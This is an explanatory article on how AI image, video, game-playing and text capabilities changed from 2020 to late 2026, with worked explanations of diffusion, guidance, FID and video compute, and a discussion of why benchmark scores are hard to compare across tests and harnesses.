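# AI capabilities since 2020 in images, video, StarCraft and text, and the difficulty of measuring and forecasting them

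## What a capability trend is, and where AI stood in 2020

An AI capability is something an artificial intelligence system can do under stated conditions, such as drawing a face, continuing a news story or winning a game of StarCraft. A capability trend is a series of such results in date order. People use these trends to judge how fast AI is improving and to guess what it will be able to do next.

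Around 2020, the sharpest image generators could each draw only one kind of subject, video generators produced low-resolution clips a few seconds long, and language models wrote short passages that became incoherent as they got longer. As of late 2026, commercial products make pictures and video with spoken dialogue on request, and general-purpose models write working software. StarCraft, a video game in which players build bases and armies in real time, is an exception to this progress. A program built specifically for StarCraft reached the game's top league in 2019, but the strongest general-purpose models of 2026 still play like beginners.

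Capability is different from use. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, says people make 4 billion images a week with its tools, according to Mediasat's *OpenAI’s new Images 2.6 model can create animated GIFs* (2026). That figure measures demand, and a tool that makes mediocre pictures could reach it too.

### Networks, parameters and training

A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic. It takes in numbers, such as the brightness of pixels or codes for pieces of words, multiplies and adds them in layer after layer, and outputs other numbers. The adjustable numbers inside the network, mostly multipliers, are its parameters. Software sets the parameters during training. It feeds the network many examples, measures how far each output is from the desired one, and shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the error.

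A language model is a neural network trained to predict the next token of a text, where a token is often a piece of a word. The software produces an article by repeatedly running the model and adding the predicted token to the text. The best-known language model of 2020 was OpenAI's GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters. Brown, Mann and colleagues trained it on 300 billion tokens, mostly from web pages but also from books and Wikipedia (*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, 2020).

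Those two numbers are enough to estimate the training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that went into training, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). For each token, the network does about one multiplication and one addition per parameter to make its prediction. Working out the corrections costs about twice as much again. That makes six operations per parameter per token:

6 × 175 billion parameters × 300 billion tokens ≈ 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP

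The estimate leaves out one component of the network, which typically accounts for less than a tenth of the total. Brown and colleagues used the same method to estimate that training T5-11B, an earlier large language model, took 3.3 × 10²² FLOP, roughly a tenth of GPT-3's figure. Training compute is very useful for drawing trends because a FLOP in 2026 is the same as a FLOP in 2020, but it doesn't directly measure what a model can do.

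GPT-3 was an early general model, one trained on broad data and applied to many tasks without retraining. A user could type a few English sentences with their French translations, then a new English sentence, and GPT-3 would follow the pattern and translate it. GPT-2, its 1.5-billion-parameter predecessor, mostly lacked this ability, according to *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021). A specialised system is trained for a single task. The most important example here is AlphaStar, the StarCraft program that the AI company DeepMind presented in 2019.

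### What a capability claim has to state

"AI can play StarCraft" is too vague to check. A usable claim specifies the task, the conditions, the success rate and the group the system is compared with.

In *AlphaStar* (2019), DeepMind announced the first AI to reach the highest league of a major esport while playing the full game. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues report in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* that AlphaStar played the full game of StarCraft II anonymously on the official online matchmaking system, which picked the maps and opponents. A software layer capped how fast AlphaStar could act. Its rating was above 99.8% of officially ranked human players. Vinyals and colleagues note that these conditions could not measure how AlphaStar would do against an opponent who played it repeatedly and looked for weaknesses, so the 99.8% figure applies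 only to play against strangers.

Test conditions matter just as much for language models. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, GPT-3 answered 64.3% correctly when given only an instruction, 68.0% when also given one worked example, and 71.2% when given many. On Natural Questions, another factual question set, its score rose from 14.6% with only an instruction to 29.9% with many examples. Someone who saw the lower figure in one year's report and the higher figure in the next would conclude that capability had doubled, though the model was the same.

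TriviaQA and Natural Questions are benchmarks, fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare systems. The harness is the software around a model during a test (its tools, memory, prompts and limits). A harness for GPT-3 did little more than paste examples in front of a question, while a 2026 harness may let a model compile and run programs and read the results. In both cases, the score measures the combined performance of the model and the harness.

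A human baseline is the score of a stated group of people on the same tasks. On HellaSwag, where the task is to pick the best ending for a story or a set of instructions, people score 95.6%, and GPT-3 reached 79.3%. Part of that gap exists because HellaSwag's questions were selected to be hard for language models and easy for people. A benchmark is saturated when the best systems score so near the ceiling that it no longer separates them or shows further progress.

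### Images, video, StarCraft and text around 2020

The sharpest generated images of the time came from generative adversarial networks, or GANs. A GAN consists of two networks trained against each other. The generator turns random numbers into an image, and the discriminator scores images as real or generated. Training pushes the generator to make images that the discriminator scores as real, and the discriminator to get better at telling real images from generated ones.

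Image generators already produced very good results within a narrow subject. In *Analyzing and Improving the Image Quality of StyleGAN*, Karras, Laine and colleagues (2019) trained one network on 70,000 photographs of faces to generate new faces at 1024 × 1024 pixels, and another on 893,000 pictures of cars to generate new cars at 512 × 384. Each network could generate only the subject it was trained on, and it worked from random numbers rather than a written request. They also removed a telltale flaw of the previous version of StyleGAN, a blob resembling a water droplet that appeared in most of its images.

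Video was far behind. Clark, Donahue and Simonyan (2019), in *Adversarial Video Generation on Complex Datasets*, trained a GAN on about 500,000 ten-second YouTube clips covering 600 kinds of human action. A user could choose a category, such as riding a bike, but could not describe a scene. The longest clips were 48 frames, about four seconds, at 128 × 128 pixels. At 256 × 256, the limit was 12 frames, about one second. Textures looked good even at the larger size, but Clark and colleagues found that coherent objects became harder to generate as resolution rose.

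AlphaStar was the most impressive of the four compared with people, but also the narrowest. Even within StarCraft II, DeepMind used a separate agent for each of the three playable races.

GPT-3 wrote short passages well. Brown and colleagues showed people in the United States news articles of about 200 words and asked which ones a machine had written. Participants were right 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They could spot poor machine text, since they were right 86% of the time with articles from a deliberately bad model. Accuracy was also 52% in a smaller experiment with articles of about 500 words. But over longer passages, GPT-3 repeated itself, became less coherent and sometimes contradicted itself. It could process at most 2,048 tokens at once. It also had trouble with questions about everyday physics, such as whether cheese will melt in a fridge.

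### The same four in late 2026

OpenAI's image generator of November 2026, Images 2.6, makes posters, product shots and animated GIFs, and can start from a rough hand-drawn sketch. OpenAI says it also keeps characters and products more consistent between edits than the previous version did. An earlier release in the same line, ChatGPT Images 2.0, produced images at up to 2K resolution, according to PSM7's *OpenAI запустила нову модель ChatGPT*, a Ukrainian news report. That is about twice the width of the AI-generated faces of 2019. Most of the improvement since then has been in the range of subjects and in how closely a user can direct the picture, which resolution doesn't measure.

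Pixel counts do help measure progress in video. Google's Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash, generally available since November 5, 2026, generates clips of 3 to 15 seconds with dialogue, and users can upscale them to 4K, according to Mediasat's *Google launches Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash, cuts video generation price by 30%* (2026). One widescreen frame at 720p, the model's usual resolution, has 921,600 pixels, more than the 786,432 in the entire 48-frame clip of 2019. ByteDance's Seedance 2.5 makes longer clips, of 30 seconds, with built-in audio, according to The Decoder's *China's MiniMax H3 is the first open model to top an AI video ranking*.

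Researchers have tested general models on StarCraft in two ways, both using Brood War, an older game in the series than the one AlphaStar played. In *Brood War Bench*, Swerdlow had models play one another directly over 171 matches and judged that none got beyond beginner level. In *StarSkirmish Bench v0.2*, McPheeters (2026) instead gave each model an hour to write a program that plays the game. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, wrote programs that won 7% of their games against three of the strongest programs written by people.

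That second test is also a result about text, since a computer program is text. Writing a program that can play a full game is a very different task from imitating 200 words of news, and this difference matters when reading the last row of the table.

| Capability | Around 2020 | Late 2026 | Sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images | Dec 2019: 1024 × 1024 faces, one subject per network | Nov 2026: posters, products and GIFs on request | Karras and colleagues; Mediasat |
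| Video | Jul 2019: 4 seconds at 128 × 128 | Nov 2026: 15 seconds with dialogue, upscaled to 4K | Clark and colleagues; Mediasat |
| StarCraft | Oct 2019: specialised system above 99.8% of ranked players | Sep 2026: general models at beginner level | Vinyals and colleagues; Swerdlow |
| Text | May 2020: 200-word news articles, spotted 52% of the time | Oct 2026: a working C++ game program in one hour | Brown and colleagues; McPheeters |

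### Why two scores seldom share a scale

No row of the table allows a subtraction. To see exactly why, write S(model, test, harness) for the score of a model on a test in a harness. Someone measuring progress wants this difference:

S(new model, old test, old harness) − S(old model, old test, old harness)

What the published record usually offers is this one:

S(new model, new test, new harness) − S(old model, old test, old harness)

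The second difference equals the first plus the change in the new model's score when it moves from the old test and harness to the new ones. Measuring that change requires running the new model on the old test. Often nobody does this, and sometimes it would not help. Readers could tell GPT-3's short news articles from human ones with only 52% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%, so a far better writer could hardly improve on that score unless readers mistook its articles for human work more often than they would by guessing. Running the old system on the new test can also fail, because a network that only draws faces cannot respond to a request for a poster.

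Even scores within a single paper may not be comparable. Clark and colleagues scored their 64 × 64 clips with the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), where lower is better, and got 0.85 for 12 frames and 13.75 for 48. They warn that the scores for different lengths are separate metrics, so these don't show that the longer clips are sixteen times worse. A deeper problem is that FID can miss differences in quality that people see easily, as Karras and colleagues show with generators that have identical scores. FID uses another neural network to reduce real and generated images to lists of features, then compares the lists. Karras and colleagues suspect that this network responds mostly to texture, while people look at shape.

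The test setup and scoring of one StarCraft benchmark changed in under three weeks. In the first version of *StarSkirmish Bench* (McPheeters, 2026), published on September 26, 2026, every model ran in the same harness, and scores were scaled so that the weakest demonstration program got 0 and the top human-written program got 100. GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 were practically tied for first place. In the October 15 version, each model ran in its own maker's harness, most at a higher reasoning setting, and the scores were plain win rates. Astra now clearly led, and Opus 5.5 was in a practical three-way tie for third. Neither model had been replaced between versions, but the published scores alone are not enough to tell how much of the new gap came from the harness, the reasoning setting or luck.

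Even on the same test, a result can mislead because it depends on the comparison group. In Swerdlow's matches, Astra at its highest listed effort won all 18 of its games. Swerdlow thinks a human beginner with one simple early attack would have beaten every model in every game, though he reports no matches against such beginners. Both can be true, because a 100% win rate against other language models measures something different from a place above 99.8% of ranked human players.

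People also judge AI by their own informal standards, which seem to have risen. In 2019 Clark and colleagues presented four seconds of thumbnail-sized video as a level of fidelity not yet achieved on material so varied. In 2026 Google lists fast sports action and complex physics among the things its video model still gets wrong. Business Today's *ChatGPT Images 2.6 is here* treats details that shift between rounds of editing as one of the biggest frustrations of AI image editing, a complaint that could hardly arise with a generator that took no instructions. These remarks come from researchers, a company and a headline writer, not a survey of the public, but they suggest that "impressive" can describe both a 2019 clip and a 2026 clip even when the two differ greatly in quality.

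## How image generators work and how their pictures improved

The face and car generators of 2019 took no written instructions. Most of the generators that replaced them are diffusion models, networks trained to remove noise from pictures. To make a new picture, the software starts from pure noise and gradually removes it. *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (Ho and colleagues, 2020) set out the version that most later work builds on. The method's other uses include video generation, protein synthesis and weather forecasting, according to *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models in Six Simple Steps* (Turner, Diaconu and colleagues, 2024).

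### Adding noise and removing it

Training starts by ruining real pictures. A picture x_0 is a long list of numbers, each the brightness of one colour at one pixel. The software mixes it with a list of random numbers e of the same length. In slightly different notation, *Generative Modeling Perspective for Control and Reasoning in Robotics* (2024) gives the mixture at step t as:

x_t = √a_t · x_0 + √(1 − a_t) · e

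The number a_t falls from almost 1 at the first step to almost 0 at the last, so the picture fades as the noise grows. If a pixel has the value 0.8, its noise is −0.4, and a_t is 0.25, the noisy pixel is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.866 × (−0.4), or about 0.054.

The network receives the noisy picture and the step number, and predicts the noise, e. Training shrinks the squared difference between this prediction and the real noise. Because the software added the noise, the right answer is always available and nobody has to label anything. Rearranging the formula also recovers the original picture from a correct prediction of the noise. In the example, this gives (0.054 + 0.346) / 0.5 = 0.8.

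That raises an obvious question: why not remove all the noise in one go? The trouble is that a very noisy input is compatible with a huge number of different pictures. The guess with the smallest expected squared error is the average of all of them, which is a blur. So the software uses the guess only to take a small step. It works out the estimated clean picture x̂_0 from the predicted noise ê, then mixes the two again with slightly less noise than before:

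x_(t−1) = √a_(t−1) · x̂_0 + √(1 − a_(t−1)) · ê

This is the simplest form of the step; Ho and colleagues also add a little fresh noise each time. After each step, fewer pictures are compatible with the input, so the next guess is sharper. The broad layout usually settles before the fine texture. Different starting noise leads to a different picture, so the same prompt can produce many variations.

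### Steering with a prompt

A network called a text encoder turns each token of the prompt into a list of numbers. The denoising network uses these lists through a mechanism called cross-attention. For each region of the picture, it computes how relevant each token is and adds a mix of the tokens' numbers, weighted by relevance, to the region's own. This lets the word "red" influence the part of the picture that is turning into a cube. But the mechanism doesn't guarantee that "red" will affect only the cube and not the ball beside it. The network has to learn that from captioned pictures, and often learns it imperfectly.

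A prompt fed in this way has a fairly weak effect. Ho and Salimans strengthened it with a method they describe in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance* (2022). They train a single network both with the description and with an empty placeholder in its place. When making a picture, the software runs the network twice at every step, with and without the prompt, and exaggerates the difference. With w as the guidance weight, the formula in *A Review on Generative AI For Text-To-Image and Image-To-Image Generation* (2025) amounts to:

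ê = ê_without + w · (ê_with − ê_without)

At w = 0 the prompt has no effect, and at w = 1 the software uses the prompted prediction. Above 1, it goes past the prompted prediction, further from what the network would predict without a prompt. Suppose the network predicts noise of 0.20 for some pixel without the prompt and 0.30 with it. At w = 7.5, a common setting for Stable Diffusion, the software uses 0.95.

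Guidance doubles the computation per step. It also makes the results more alike, because it pushes every picture towards the most typical match for the prompt. Developers still used it in OpenAI's GLIDE and DALL-E 2, Google's Imagen and the Stable Diffusion series, according to *Generative Models* (2026), a survey of the field.

### Compressing the picture first

A colour picture of 512 × 512 pixels consists of 786,432 numbers, and a plain diffusion model processes all of them at every step. Rombach and colleagues avoided this in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (2021) by using an autoencoder, a pair of networks in which one compresses a picture and the other restores it. The diffusion process runs entirely on the compressed version, called the latent, and the second network turns the finished latent into a full picture.

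In Stable Diffusion, which grew out of this work, the latent of a 512 × 512 picture is a 64 × 64 grid with four numbers in each cell. That makes 16,384 numbers, 48 times fewer than in the picture. This reduction is a large part of why people could run Stable Diffusion on a home graphics card. But it leaves only four numbers for each patch of 8 × 8 pixels, which originally had 192, so the restoring network reproduces small lettering and distant faces less reliably than a large patch of sky.

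### Pictures as sequences of tokens

The other main method, autoregressive generation, produces a picture much as a language model produces text. OpenAI's first DALL-E worked this way. One network compressed a 256 × 256 picture into a 32 × 32 grid of tokens, each chosen from a fixed list of 8,192. A second network predicted the 1,024 picture tokens one at a time, each from the caption and the tokens before it.

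A diffusion model can revise the whole picture at every step, while a basic autoregressive model cannot change the tokens it has already produced. The advantage of the autoregressive approach is that one network can handle both text and pictures, so a chat model can use what it has learned from text about the layout of a restaurant menu when it draws one. The two methods also work well together. A language model can produce a sequence that determines the content, and a diffusion model can turn that sequence into pixels.

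Developers have become less open about which method they use. OpenAI described the image generator it built into GPT-4o in March 2025 as autoregressive, but did not disclose the method behind the April 2026 version, ChatGPT Images 2.0. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* lists sources of training data and many safety results for the next version but doesn't name its method either. Google DeepMind's *Nano Banana* page describes Google's image models as built on Gemini, its general model, which is consistent with either method or a mixture.

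Outsiders can more easily check how open models work. Stability AI published the method behind Stable Diffusion 3 in 2024. The model uses a close relative of diffusion that mixes picture and noise along a straight line and trains the network to predict the direction between them. Ideogram released the code and weights (the trained parameters) of its 4.0 model, according to The Decoder's *Ideogram 4.0 drops as an open-weight model with native 2K resolution*.

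Trilogy AI's *How the Machines Finally Learned to Draw* takes OpenAI's plan to retire DALL-E 2 and DALL-E 3 in May 2026 as a sign that the era of pure diffusion is over. The retirement of two old products is weak evidence for that, particularly since OpenAI hasn't explained how their latest replacement works.

### From DALL-E to Images 2.6

DALL-E, which OpenAI presented in January 2021, could attempt a much wider range of subjects than earlier image generators. These included nearly anything a caption described, even things that rarely appear in photographs, such as an armchair shaped like an avocado. Its pictures were small and often smudged. Latent diffusion, introduced in December 2021, reduced the computation needed to generate images.

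In April 2022 OpenAI released DALL-E 2, a diffusion model that produced much more realistic pictures at 1024 × 1024 pixels. It relied on CLIP, a pair of networks that OpenAI had trained to match pictures with captions. A month later Google presented Imagen, which used a large language model trained only on text as its text encoder. Google found that enlarging this encoder improved the pictures more than enlarging the diffusion network did, so part of the problem had been how models processed the request. Stability AI released Stable Diffusion in August 2022 with downloadable weights, so anyone could modify it.

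DALL-E 3, released in autumn 2023, improved mainly because of its training captions. The text that accompanies a picture on the web rarely describes where things are in the picture. OpenAI trained a separate model to write detailed descriptions of pictures and used these for 95% of the training captions. The resulting generator followed long prompts much better.

In 2025, image generation moved into chat models. OpenAI opened its GPT-4o generator to developers in April as gpt-image-1, and Google started its Nano Banana series late that summer. Users could now ask for a picture and then for changes to it in the same conversation. Much of the later progress has been in editing. OpenAI's *The new ChatGPT Images is here* (2025) announced GPT Image 1.5 in December, with more precise edits and up to four times the speed.

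OpenAI released ChatGPT Images 2.0, which runs on the model GPT Image 2, on April 21, 2026. In its announcement, OpenAI promised accurate charts and scientific diagrams, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils Image Model That’s Better at Charts and Diagrams* (2026). The main technical addition was a planning stage. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s new image model reasons before it draws* reports that the system works out the composition and the spatial relations between objects before it generates anything, and that it can search the web. Neurohive's *ChatGPT Images 2.0* adds that it checks the number of objects and the constraints in the prompt. Google's Nano Banana Pro already had the same core ability, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 is a breakthrough that could fundamentally reshape graphic generation*. Better pictures may therefore result as much from the reasoning beforehand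 as from the network that generates the image.

Three more releases followed by early November:

- On September 8, OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5* (2026) announced better preservation of people and objects from reference photos, and edits that leave the rest of the picture alone.
- In October, Google replaced Nano Banana 2 with Nano Banana 2.1. It accepts up to 14 reference pictures and costs about half as much, 3.4 cents for a 1K picture (roughly 1,000 pixels across), according to Finance.ua's *Google выпустила новую модель генерации изображений Nano Banana 2.1*.
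- On November 4, OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026) announced a further 50% gain in speed. Developers also got a setting for how much the model plans a scene before drawing it, separate from the setting for detail, as Mediasat reports.

These are mostly companies' claims about their own products, but they show how the competition has changed. In 2022 developers advertised what their models could draw, and in late 2026 they advertise speed, price and the ability to edit part of a picture without changing the rest.

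### Hands, lettering and relations

Malformed hands, illegible text, and objects in the wrong relation to each other are useful for following progress because anyone can spot these mistakes. Stability AI named all three as weaknesses of SDXL, the model it released in July 2023.

The most famous flaw was in hands, which generators in 2022 regularly drew with six or seven fingers. Hands are small in most photographs, they take many shapes, fingers hide one another, and captions almost never mention how many are visible. A network can learn that a finger usually has another finger next to it without learning how many fingers a hand has. The problem became much less common during 2023, and the tests have since become harder. OpenRouter, a company that gives developers access to many AI models through one service, now tests generators by asking for three fingers, according to its launch post,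 *Image Benchmarks* (Thomas, 2026). This test measures counting and following instructions rather than anatomy, so a perfect five-fingered hand would fail it.

Lettering has improved most visibly. In 2022, DALL-E 2 sometimes responded to a request for a sign with a row of letter-like shapes. By 2026, Images 2.5 could spell well enough that OpenAI tested it for dangerous knowledge by having it write its reasoning and a final answer inside a picture, then grading the answer.

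The change may look more sudden than it was. OpenRouter's *Long exact string* asks for a sale poster with one line of text, and a single wrong character fails it. The line has 56 characters, not counting spaces. If each character independently comes out right with probability p, the whole line is right with probability p⁵⁶:

| Accuracy per character | Chance of a perfect poster |
|---|---|
| 95% | 6% |
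| 99% | 57% |
| 99.9% | 95% |

Real errors aren't independent, so the exact figures aren't reliable. But the calculation shows how a few points of steady improvement can turn a model that nearly always fails into one that nearly always succeeds, which would look like a breakthrough to someone who saw only the finished posters.

Results in other scripts are less clear. Neurohive describes the multilingual text of Images 2.0 as near-perfect. *OpenAI Beefs Up ChatGPT's Image Generation Model*, a press review, found good English but doubtful Chinese. When the reviewer asked ChatGPT to read the Chinese back, it described much of the text as fake or close to gibberish. A Chinese reader would have been a better judge, and one poster is weak evidence of average quality, but "near-perfect" looks too generous. OpenRouter's *Multiple languages* tests this more directly by asking for an airport sign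 with the same word in English, Japanese, Korean and Arabic, in a fixed order. Small lettering is also still a problem. Finance.ua reports that, according to Google's own documentation, Nano Banana 2.1 sometimes blurs it in 1K pictures.

Image generators have been slowest to improve at depicting relations between objects. DALL-E 2 often mixed up the colours when asked for a red cube on top of a blue one. OpenAI said that DALL-E 3 was still unreliable with phrases such as "to the left of". Images 2.0 can handle far stranger requests. The programmer Simon Willison shared one of its pictures, in which a pelican rides a bicycle, an astronaut rides the pelican and a horse rides the astronaut. The model also gave the astronaut grasping toes and added a road sign, which Willison (2026) confirmed was not in the prompt. The picture is impressive, but people tend to share striking successes, so it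 may not be typical.

In its collection, OpenRouter tries to avoid that selection by running the same prompts on every image model it offers, 39 as of August 2026. Several prompts test whether a model gets the relations between objects right, not just the objects. In *Occlusion*, the model must draw a book that hides exactly the left third of a mug behind it. In *Mirror*, it must draw a cup and a bottle in front of a bathroom mirror, a scene chosen because many models draw a second copy of the objects where the reflection should be.

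The best-known prompt, in OpenRouter's *Full wine glass*, asks for a glass of white wine filled to the brim. According to OpenRouter, almost every photograph of wine shows a glass about a third full, so models draw that whatever the prompt specifies. A companion test asks for closed umbrellas, and others ask for a zebra without stripes and Times Square without advertising. All of these prompts contradict how the scene usually looks. OpenRouter's explanation is plausible, but it can't inspect the training data of closed models to confirm it.

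These tests identify a kind of request that models can still fail on, but they don't measure how often models fail. OpenRouter shows the pictures in a grid and lets visitors judge. Judging a picture can be hard, too. Willison (2026), in *Where’s the raccoon with the ham radio?*, asked gpt-image-1 for a crowded scene with a hidden raccoon and couldn't find one in the picture, though he may have missed it.

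### What the automatic scores measure

Looking at pictures is slow, so researchers also use software to score them. For years the standard score was FID, the comparison of feature lists that Clark and colleagues used for their short clips. The features come from Inception, a network trained to sort photographs into 1,000 categories, which outputs 2,048 of them for each picture. Over thousands of real pictures, and again over thousands of generated ones, the software computes the mean μ of the features and their covariance Σ, a table of how much each feature varies and which ones vary together. With r for real and g for generated:

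FID = ‖μ_r − μ_g‖² + Tr(Σ_r + Σ_g − 2(Σ_r Σ_g)^½)

Tr is the sum of the diagonal entries of the table. With only one feature, the formula becomes the squared difference between the means plus the squared difference between the spreads. If the real pictures have mean 0 and spread 1, and the generated ones have mean 0.5 and spread 0.8, the FID is 0.25 + 0.04 = 0.29. The second term helps detect a generator that keeps drawing the same few faces.

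But FID compares only means and covariances. Suppose it used a single feature, which is +1 for half of the real pictures and −1 for the other half, while its values for the generated pictures follow a bell curve around 0 with the same spread. The two sets are very different, but the FID is zero. FID also ignores the prompts, so the score would stay the same if every generated picture were paired with the wrong prompt.

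These gaps mattered less while generators were bad. On captioned photographs from the standard COCO collection, the developers' published FID scores fell from 12.24 for GLIDE to 10.39 for DALL-E 2 and 7.27 for Imagen, and people could see the improvement. In June 2022 another Google model, Parti, scored 7.23, almost the same as Imagen. A year later Stability AI reported that SDXL had a worse FID than two earlier versions of Stable Diffusion, even though people clearly preferred its pictures.

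Such a reversal can happen for three reasons. Once a generator matches the broad features of real photographs, its remaining errors are in details such as spelling and the number of fingers, and training a network to sort photographs into categories does little to make it sensitive to these. The reference pictures are ordinary snapshots, so a polished illustration can count as an error. Strong guidance also makes pictures more appealing but less varied, and the covariance term penalises the loss of variety.

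The CLIP score measures how well a picture matches its prompt, which FID does not. CLIP turns both the picture and the prompt into lists of numbers, and the score is the cosine of the angle between them, usually multiplied by a constant. A picture of a dog gets a low score for a prompt about a violin, but changing the order of the words in a prompt has much less effect. Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2022) found that models like CLIP often failed to tell a correct caption from one with the objects swapped, such as a horse eating grass and grass eating a horse. The score is therefore a poor test of whether a picture shows the right relations between objects. It has a further problem with DALL-E 2, which was built around CLIP and may make the same mistakes.

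GenEval, which Ghosh, Hajishirzi and Schmidt introduced in 2023, uses 553 short prompts, such as a request for a dog to the right of a bench. A detection program finds each object in the picture, and simple rules check the objects' number, colour and position. This catches errors that the other two scores miss. Stable Diffusion 1.5 drew a single requested object correctly 97% of the time but got the position of two objects right only 4% of the time. SDXL scored 98% and 15%. Yan and colleagues (2025) measured 75% on position for GPT-4o.

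That is real progress on relations, but GenEval is a narrow test. It covers only objects that its detector recognises, and it can't judge beauty, style or lettering. It can also mark a good picture wrong when the detector makes a mistake, which matters more as generators make fewer mistakes. Chang, Fang and colleagues (2025) argue in *OneIG-Bench* that the early benchmarks are no longer adequate for new models and lacked thorough tests of reasoning, text and style.

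The largest gap in common image metrics is editing. OpenAI warns developers that an edited picture can look excellent and still fail because the edit changed parts of the image outside the intended area. Detecting this requires comparing the picture with the version before the edit, which FID, the CLIP score and GenEval don't do in their standard forms.

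## How video generators work and what they still get wrong

A video is a sequence of still pictures, or frames, often 24 per second. Modern video generators produce many frames together, often the whole clip. If an image generator made each frame separately, each run would start from different noise, and a prompt for a dog on a beach would produce a different dog in every frame. Producing the frames together makes them agree much better but takes a lot of computation.

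### Patches of space and time

*Video generation models as world simulators* (2024) outlines the method behind Sora, OpenAI's video generator. A compression network first shrinks a clip in space and time. Software then cuts the result into spacetime patches, small blocks that each cover a square of the picture for a few frames. Sora processes these patches as a language model processes tokens.

To make a clip, the software fills a grid of patches with noise. The grid's dimensions set the length and shape of the video. A diffusion model removes the noise from all the patches together over many steps, guided by the prompt, and a decoder turns the finished patches into pixels. Sora's network predicts the clean patches instead of the noise.

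The network is a transformer, which uses self-attention: the calculation for each patch draws on all the other patches. This lets the dog's ear in the first second influence its ear in the fourth, but it doesn't guarantee that they match, because the network has to learn from its training videos that dogs keep their colour. Hidden objects are harder still. While a ball is behind a tree, no patch shows it, so the ball that comes out the other side depends entirely on patches from before it disappeared.

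### Why clips last seconds

A rough calculation shows how quickly the patches add up. MAGI-1, an open video model from the Beijing company Sand.ai, compresses video 8 times in width and height and 4 times in time, according to ComfyUI Wiki's *Sand AI Releases MAGI-1* (2025). Suppose that each patch then covers a 2 × 2 square of the compressed picture, a common choice. It represents 16 × 16 pixels over 4 frames, so the number of patches is:

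N = (width / 16) × (height / 16) × (frames per second × seconds / 4)

At 720p (1280 × 720 pixels) and 24 frames per second, each second of video contains 80 × 45 × 6, or 21,600, patches. Doubling the video's length doubles the number of patches, and doubling both its width and height quadruples it.

The work grows faster than the number of patches, because self-attention compares every patch with every other. If the transformer represents each patch as a list of d numbers, one layer needs roughly this many operations:

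N × (24d² + 4Nd)

The first term covers processing each patch separately, and the second covers the comparisons. The comparisons require more computation than the per-patch processing once N is greater than 6d. With d = 5,120, a realistic size for a large video model, a 720p clip reaches that point at a length of about 1.4 seconds.

| Clip | Patches | Work per step, relative to the first row |
|---|---|---|
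| 5 s at 720p | 108,000 | 1 |
| 15 s at 720p | 324,000 | 8 |
| 15 s at 1080p | 729,000 | 37 |
| 60 s at 720p | 1,296,000 | 115 |
| 30 s at 1080p | 1,458,000 | 145 |

The limit of a few seconds comes mostly from the amount of computation required. Developers reduce it by compressing the video more strongly or by comparing each patch with only some of the others. They also generate the video at low resolution and then enlarge it. ByteDance's *Waver* (2025) works at 720p and then upscales to 1080p. *MAGI-2 Preview*, a later Sand.ai model, removes the noise at low resolution before a second network refines the clip to 1080p. Working at low resolution can save a lot of time. On a single chip, *daVinci-MagiHuman*, a model for videos of people, takes 2 seconds to make a five-second clip at 256p and 38 seconds at 1080p.

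Another option is to generate the video in chunks rather than all at once. In AlphaNeural's *MAGI-1*, the model generates chunks of 24 frames and starts each one when the previous chunk is partly denoised, with up to four in progress at once. In principle, this allows videos of any length, but each chunk builds on earlier ones, so a small error in a face can grow as the video continues.

### Adding sound and joining shots

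Early generators made silent clips, and users added sound with other software. Google's Veo 3 (May 2025) generated video and sound together. Kling 2.6, from the Chinese company Kuaishou, later generated video with voices, sound effects and background noise in a single pass, according to Data Phoenix's *Kling VIDEO 2.6 introduces simultaneous video and audio generation*.

Video generators can produce sound by extending the method they use for pictures. Another compression network turns the soundtrack into tokens, and the software adds noise to these too. In daVinci-MagiHuman, one transformer processes text, video and audio tokens together using only self-attention. The patches that show a speaker's lips closing and the audio tokens for a "b" can therefore influence each other while both are still noisy. Sound adds little computation, because a second of audio typically needs dozens of tokens,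 while a second of 720p video needs thousands of patches.

Longer films still come from separate shots. A user can supply pictures of a character or a product so that it looks the same in each shot. The user can also set how a shot begins and ends, which Google's *Gemini Omni 1.1 Flash lets you build with more control* describes as a way to get smooth transitions and complex camera moves. The same model can extend a clip ten seconds at a time to a total of 40 seconds, but it uses at most ten seconds of the earlier video, according to DataNorth's *Google releases Gemini Omni 1.1 Flash with 4K video output*. So a scar visible only in the opening seconds could disappear by the end unless the user supplies it again. TechRepublic's *Google Upgrades Gemini AI Video* says complex projects may still need ordinary editing software.

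Some video generators can now cut between shots within a single clip. Sand.ai's MAGI-2 can go from a wide shot of two people meeting to a close-up of a face, according to IT之家's *Sand.ai 发布视频生成模型 MAGI-2，1080P 每秒 0.5 元*, a Chinese news report. MAGI-2 costs $0.08 per second of video, so the footage for a 90-minute film would cost $432 if every first take were usable. The hard part is getting usable takes that fit together.

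### From silent clips to 30 seconds with dialogue

In October 2022, Google's Imagen Video made silent clips of about five seconds at 1280 × 768 pixels. Phenaki, another Google research model from the same month, could make videos lasting minutes, but only at 128 × 128. The public could not use either model.

When OpenAI presented Sora in February 2024, it seemed able to generate videos of up to a minute at up to 1920 × 1080. The version OpenAI released that December was limited to 20 seconds according to its own announcement, or 22 according to AFP's report in Malay Mail. OpenAI followed it in September 2025 with Sora 2, which added dialogue and sound effects (*Sora 2 is here*, 2025).

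OpenAI then closed the product. Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026) reported the decision in March and noted that Sora was using a lot of computing power when it was scarce. OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation* gives April 26, 2026 as the closing date for the app and website, and September 24 for developers' access. In October OpenAI was discussing access to Sora with a film start-up co-founded by Bill Peebles, Sora's former research lead, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI’s Video Model Sora Could Get a Second Act* (2026). The closure shows that Sora was expensive relative to OpenAI's other priorities. Other companies kept releasing better generators, so the closure is not evidence that the technology had stalled.

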